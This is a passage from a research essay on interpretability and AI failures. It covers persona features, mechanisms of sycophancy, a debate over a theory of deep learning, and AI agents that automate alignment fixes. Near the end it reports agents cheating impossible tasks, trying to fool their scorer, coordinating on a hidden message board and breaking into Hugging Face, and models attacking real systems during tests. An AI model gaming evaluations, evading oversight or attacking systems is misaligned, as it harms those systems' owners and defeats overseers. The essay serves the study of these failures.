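The toxic-persona feature also gave an early warning, becoming more active with only 5 percent bad training data, when the misalignment score was still zero. The misalignment test first detected a problem at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. A small amount of good data reversed the damage. After 35 training steps with four examples of secure code each, almost no misalignment remained, and the same number of steps on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

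*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that strengthening bad characters only partly explains emergent misalignment. When asked to play a range of characters, a model trained on insecure code had activations that varied along fewer directions than those of the original model or one trained on secure code. Fine-tuning on insecure code may therefore also weaken the model's ability to keep characters apart.

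Together with Anthropic's maths dataset, the experiments with GPT-4o show that a model can become sycophantic as a side effect of training on something else. But the GPT-4o experiments concern malice, so they don't explain the model's flattery in April 2025.

### A probe that reads sycophancy but can't control it

Persona vectors describe a general tendency, whereas *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) examines a specific lapse. A model answers a factual question correctly, the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer. The study tested Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on questions from TruthfulQA.

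A probe on Gemma's residual stream at layer 15 distinguished sycophantic conversations from others with 99.6 percent accuracy. The team then steered the models against the directions learned by probes on the residual stream, the MLPs and a small set of attention heads. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong after the challenge.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
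|---|---|---|
| No change | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Steering the residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Steering the MLPs | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Steering selected attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |

Steering the residual stream did not help in Gemma, and in Llama it worked no better than steering the attention heads in a random direction. Steering the selected heads was the only method that clearly beat both random directions and the prompt. The prompt raised Gemma's correct first answers from 52.4 to 62.8 percent, but Gemma still abandoned the same share of them when challenged.

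Head steering had a smaller advantage on other tests. Reusing the directions on MMLU lowered Gemma's rate from 52.0 to 44.4 percent and Llama's from 63.9 to 58.8 percent, about the same as with the prompt. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Gemma's rate barely changed.

There may be simple reasons why the probe detects sycophancy better than it steers it. The paper's example of a sycophantic conversation differs from the non-sycophantic version only in the model's second reply, so the probe may partly detect that the model has already apologized. A probe also favours consistent differences over large ones, like the best classifier in Ilyas and colleagues' Gaussian case. It might give a weight of 1 to a noisy feature that averages 1 in sycophantic conversations and −1 in the others, and a weight of 40 to a steadier feature that averages 0.1 and −0.1 respectively. Moving the activations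 by a distance of 1 in the probe's direction then changes the first feature by only 0.025. Moving them the same distance along the difference between the averages, as a persona vector does, changes it by 0.995. If later layers respond mainly to the first feature, the probe's direction will steer badly.

Genadi and colleagues also compared their sycophancy directions with truthfulness directions from earlier work. Steering Gemma towards truthfulness made its answers more accurate but didn't stop it from changing those answers under pressure. A model's ability to find a correct answer therefore seems partly separate from its tendency to keep it. The attention heads that best revealed sycophancy attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, while the least informative heads spread their attention more evenly over the conversation.

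### How a stated opinion redirects the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, followed the user's opinion through the network layer by layer. They used multiple-choice science questions from MMLU and ended each prompt with the words "I believe the answer is (", so the next token was the model's answer. Each question appeared in three versions:

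- In the plain run, the user gives no opinion and the model answers correctly, for example with D for helium.
- In the deceptive run, the user says the answer is B, hydrogen, and the model agrees.
- In the label-swapped run, the user gives no opinion, but helium is now labelled B and hydrogen D. The model correctly answers B.

The model's answer changes from D to B in both of the last two runs, but only the deceptive run contains an opinion. Anything that happens in the deceptive run but not in the label-swapped run must therefore come from the opinion, not from the change of letter.

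The team first used the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to the residual stream at every layer to see which token would be most likely if the model stopped there. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities of all four answers stayed near 25 percent up to layer 16. From layer 17, the correct answer became the most likely in the plain run, and the user's answer became the most likely in the deceptive run. The paper calls this step answer retrieval. The logit lens can detect only information that the output weights can already convert into token scores, so it would miss an opinion stored in another form.

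Patching doesn't have this limitation. At one layer at a time, Chen and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last token of the deceptive or label-swapped run with its value from the plain run. They measured how far this restored the original answer by

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the changed one, and "target" is the run being patched. If $\Delta$ is 4 in the plain run, −2 in the deceptive run and 1 after patching, the score is 0.5, meaning that patching undid half the change.

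Patching began to restore the original answer at around layer 12 in the deceptive run, but had almost no effect before layer 17 in the label-swapped run. The opinion therefore reaches the last token, a step the paper calls opinion registration, about five layers before the model retrieves an answer.

### Opinion heads

The same patching on single attention heads revealed two groups. Heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both comparisons, so they retrieve answers whether or not the user has given an opinion. A few earlier heads mattered only in the deceptive run. Probes could read the user's answer from these opinion heads but could not read the correct answer well. Patching the top four in Llama cut the share of questions on which it agreed with the user from 100 to 13.5 percent. (The rate starts at 100 percent because the researchers had selected questions on which the opinion changed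 the model's answer.)

Ablating a single opinion head raised accuracy in Llama's deceptive run by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy in the plain run by at most 6. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads, and the best single-head ablation raised accuracy by only 16 and 18 points, respectively. Ablation removes everything a head does, so a small drop in accuracy on these science questions doesn't guarantee a small drop on other tasks.

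The researchers changed the form of the user's opinion to check that the heads weren't just copying an answer letter. In Llama, eight of the ten most important early heads were the same on free-form trivia questions, which have no answer letters. Eight were also the same when the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element instead of naming it. None of the ten met the criteria for an induction head, which copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

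The opinion heads seem to pass on a pointer to the user's answer rather than the answer itself. When the researchers moved the output of answer-retrieval heads to an unrelated trivia question, the first question's answer became much more likely there. Moving the output of opinion heads had about one-fifth of that effect, as expected if the output is a pointer, because the text it refers to is missing from the new question.

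### Doubt without a suggested answer

A user who asks only "Are you sure?" gives the model no alternative to adopt. In Llama, only four of the ten most important heads were the same as when the user proposed an answer. Several of the other six carried the model's original, correct answer just before it gave its second one. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the correct answer.

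This result distinguishes two cases that the reward calculations for sycophancy could not. When the user states an opinion, the model retrieves the user's answer from the start, and the activations at the last token show no sign that the right answer was ahead. When the user only expresses doubt, the right answer is present in the activations, but the model still gives a different one. The evidence for the second case is weaker. It rests partly on probes, and Gemma changed its answer so rarely under plain doubt that only 12 examples were usable, too few to analyse.

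Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that another division, between agreement with false claims and agreement with opinions that have no right answer, varied by model. In Gemma-3-12B, the steering vectors for the two were nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.84, and each controlled both behaviours. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was −0.11. Steering with Llama's opinion vector could change how often it endorsed opinions by 59 percentage points, while the factual vector changed this by only 19. Using the two vectors separately reduced the rate of endorsed opinions to 7 percent, compared with 14 percent for a single combined vector.

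Sycophancy has several mechanisms, and models differ in how much those mechanisms overlap. A developer who finds a sycophancy direction in one model can't assume that it covers every kind of sycophancy in another model.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Opinion heads exist before a model is fine-tuned into a chatbot. When Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, seven of the top ten early heads were the same as in the chatbot. Fine-tuning more than doubled the average effect of the chatbot's ten strongest opinion heads, from 0.051 to 0.116 on the patching score, and left the answer-retrieval heads almost unchanged.

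Behavioural tests also suggest that sycophancy starts early in training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. On questions with two possible opinions, the base models sided with the user about 72 percent of the time and the finished models 92 to 94 percent. In two of the models, most of that rise came from fine-tuning on example answers. Across three tests and three models, training on human preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a test in which users dispute correct answers, all three finished models gave in less often than their base versions.

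The team also scored the training data along a sycophancy direction, much as Anthropic had done. In each model, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example answers, not preferences. The team did not retrain a model without those datasets, so the scores don't prove that the examples caused the sycophancy.

These results are compatible with the reward explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, training a model to maximise a reward increases sycophancy only if agreeable answers tend to get higher rewards, and the preference data for these three models may have favoured agreement less than ChatGPT users did.

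### Larger models and GPT-4o

All the work on sycophancy heads used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of it used questions with one right answer. Flattering someone's business plan or encouraging an impulsive decision may involve other parts of the network.

Developers can look inside much larger models, and some do so before release. Anthropic describes in its system cards how it has tried interpretability methods as practical tools for assessing alignment. One card includes sycophancy tests run while researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated, which can show whether the model behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Another card covers large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning.

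There appears to be no published study of what changed inside GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI has both versions of the model, and less than two months after the update, Wang and colleagues published their method for comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. OpenAI could use this method to rank features by how much more active they became on ordinary requests for advice after the update, then test whether subtracting the top ones removed the flattery. The method might not work as well on the April update, because Wang and colleagues designed it for short fine-tuning on narrow data, and the update combined several changes.

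## Is a general theory of deep learning emerging, and what has failure contributed to it?

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in an award speech at the field's main conference that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists had discovered useful things about metals and glass, he said, but their explanations were wrong. One of his examples was batch normalization. Engineers used it because it worked, and they explained its success by a reduction in internal covariate shift without much evidence. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that engineering often comes before theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also warned that researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than a decade because the theory was missing.

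Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is now forming. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with branches of physics such as statistical mechanics, which predicts the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. Learning mechanics would predict coarse quantities, such as a network's loss, from how training works. Co-author Jeremy Cohen's team named the edge of stability, so the paper is partly a case for its authors' own field.

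### Five lines of evidence

Some simplified networks can be solved exactly. A deep linear network has no nonlinear functions, so it just multiplies its input by one matrix after another, but its weights still learn in a nonlinear way. Take a network with two layers of one weight each, both equal to $w$, that should learn to multiply its input by $s$. With a squared-error loss and very small steps, the product $a = w^2$ follows

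$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a)$$

If $a$ starts at 0.001, it reaches half its target value at time 1.0 when $s$ is 4, and at time 3.5 when $s$ is 1. In larger linear networks with suitable starting weights, each component of the task follows an equation of this kind, so the network learns the strong components first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

The second line of evidence comes from limits, such as networks with infinitely wide layers. These networks train in one of two ways, depending on how strongly the last layer's weights are scaled down. If the weights are scaled by $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the width, each weight barely moves and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. If they are scaled by $1/N$, the weights have to move further and the network learns new features. The same thing happens at ordinary sizes. Simon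 and colleagues trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the smaller network. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

Many theorists assume that real networks approximate infinitely large ones, much as a weather model's grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved this. They say the assumption would be false if being finite gave networks some general benefit they couldn't get any other way.

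The third line is a set of simple laws found by measurement. The best known are scaling laws, in which the loss falls as a power of computing, data or network size. If the exponent for computing is 0.05, every tenfold increase multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, a reduction of 11 percent. Nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponents of realistic models in advance.

Theory has also made some training settings easier to choose. The maximal update parametrization is the main success, but theory also helps with adjusting the learning rate when the batch size changes. With plain gradient descent on small batches, doubling the batch size and learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves training on nearly the same path. For optimizers like Adam, theory suggests that the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size.

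Finally, different networks often end up similar. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models, though the degree of similarity depends heavily on how it is measured. If the similarity is real, a theory could ignore many details of individual networks.

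### What the theory leaves out

Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to fail for many small or hand-built networks, and they list large gaps even where it should apply. Researchers still lack an adequate theory of natural data, a full account of why sharpness rises in realistic networks, and a settled explanation of why Adam trains language models better than plain gradient descent.

Learning mechanics also offers little insight into what a network's features mean. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality to psychology. They call interpretability "largely a qualitative science" and consider this natural, since nobody can write down a formula that tells cats from dogs. But they think learning mechanics and interpretability can help each other. Interpretability researchers usually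 assume that features are directions and that only a few are active at once, and a theory of training might show when those assumptions hold. Interpretability researchers also find phenomena for theorists to explain, such as induction heads.

### The case against

Critics of the paper say that learning mechanics has mostly explained things researchers already knew and has had little bearing on frontier language models. They accept the maximal update parametrization as an exception, but say engineers could have found its rules by experiment or from a much simpler model. That is true of the rule for Adam's learning rate, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic to derive. But the complaint seems odd, because a useful theory should produce short derivations that correctly predict the best settings for a larger model.

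A stronger objection is that the theory's aims are too modest for the paper's title. Even a finished learning mechanics would not identify the algorithm inside a particular model or enable an auditor to determine whether that model is safe. Simon and colleagues largely concede this, but defend "local theories" that help with one part of a system and that they hope will eventually support work on larger questions.

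Another response is that the mathematics is sophisticated but applies only weakly to language models, which suggests that the missing part is a theory of data. A network can generalize only because its training data and its later tasks share some structure, and nobody has a good description of that structure. Opponents reply that generalization also depends on the learner, and that a theory of data might be no more useful than the existing theory. Simon and colleagues want a theory that covers both the data and the learner. A theory that could calculate a scaling exponent from measurements of the data and the architecture could test these positions by showing how much each contributes.

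### Where the results came from

The theory's main results did not all begin with something going wrong.

| Result | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Vanishing gradients | Recurrent networks could not learn to connect distant events |
| Trainable depth | Deep networks failed to train |
| Maximal update parametrization | One infinite-width theory described networks that learned no features |
| Edge of stability | Sharpness kept settling near the same limit |
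| Scaling laws | The loss fell along a regular curve as models grew |
| Double descent | Error on new data rose with model size, then fell again |
| Grokking | Small networks began to generalize long after fitting their training data |

Even when a failure preceded its explanation, the mathematics often came from earlier work on other questions. For example, the recursions that predicted trainable depth came from Poole and colleagues' work on a different question. The failure provided a practical question and a way to check the answer.

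Several of the other results began when a theory failed to predict how a working network would behave. Under the bowl model, training at the edge of stability should diverge, yet the loss keeps falling. Double descent contradicted the textbook expectation that a model with too many adjustable numbers will do badly on new data. These surprises gave theorists something definite to explain, even though engineers had nothing to fix.

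A list like this can't show how often failures lead to theory, because it leaves out the ones that led nowhere. An engineer who saves a run by lowering the learning rate has little reason to write a paper about it. Outsiders know about PaLM's skipped batches and OPT's restarts because the two teams chose to report them, but most companies don't publish such logs. A failure that a theory explains also makes a good opening for a paper, even if the work began with the mathematics. For both reasons, failures seem to contribute more to theory than they do. A fairer estimate would start from complete training logs and count how many of the recorded problems anyone later explained.

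### Can interpretability supply a theory?

Interpretability has produced most of the detailed explanations of chatbot failures, but many of them apply to only one model. For example, the attention heads and directions behind sycophancy differ between open models, so a researcher who has found them in one model can't predict which ones will be responsible in the next.

Some explanations also sound convincing but predict little. Someone who sees that a feature is active on villains' speeches can give it a plausible name, but can't tell from the name how strongly the feature will affect an answer. Simon and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on a formal definition of a mechanistic description. They also report a split between researchers who want a full scientific theory and those who mainly want interventions that work in particular cases.

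In 2025, several groups questioned sparse autoencoders, the field's main tool for breaking activations into features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that probes built on these features were worse than ordinary probes at recognizing unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and gave the method lower priority. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, starting from different random weights, and found only about 30 percent of the features in common. If the features were the network's natural parts, the autoencoders should have agreed much more. The tool can still be useful, as it was in finding the toxic-persona feature, but steering confirmed that feature's role without requiring all of the autoencoder's features to be correct.

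### Fixing ten failures without explaining them

If developers can remove failures quickly by trial and error, they may have less need for explanations. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and got back a score based on the share of the possible improvement it had achieved on each benchmark:

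$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and human researchers 20 percent. The comparison favored the agents, because their figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten cases, by as much as 12 points,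 but the test was too small to rule out chance.

The agents worked on training methods and data, and the benchmarks measured only the resulting behaviour, so the agents didn't have to find out why a model failed. But they began with a survey of earlier research that included the causes of each failure, and their methods against jailbreaks edited the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. This was a single run, and the survey also contained ready-made recipes, so it isn't clear how much the explanations helped.

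The method also needs a benchmark. Chen and colleagues say that the agents would have nothing to improve if a failure were too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it. Nobody had a test for adversarial images or glitch tokens before someone came across them.

### Looking for causes in what agents wrote

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research to look for the cause in the agents' actions and written reasoning (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 used the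 board, and about 700 joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, as the developers of the benchmark estimate is the case for 30 to 40 percent of its targets. The agents looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce answers that would pass. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they kept looking for a way to fool it. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

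This explains what triggered the agents' behaviour, but not why they were disposed to react that way. METR could not query the main model, and the agreed scope excluded how its training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier called for investigations that would trace such behaviour to particular reinforcement-learning runs. The team also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, and it sometimes took a while to notice their mistakes.

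A model's stated reasons can also mislead. Anthropic investigated cases in which its own models attacked real systems during tests. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic at first thought this was why they attacked. It then reran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, editing the evidence about whether the systems were real. Making it clearer that they were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The stated belief therefore explained much less of the behavior than Anthropic had first thought.

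Anthropic also examined the models' activations and found only weak evidence that the models' statements differed from their internal state. It searched the training data and found no single root cause. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced this kind of biased reasoning on a separate test, even though Anthropic did not yet know what had caused it.
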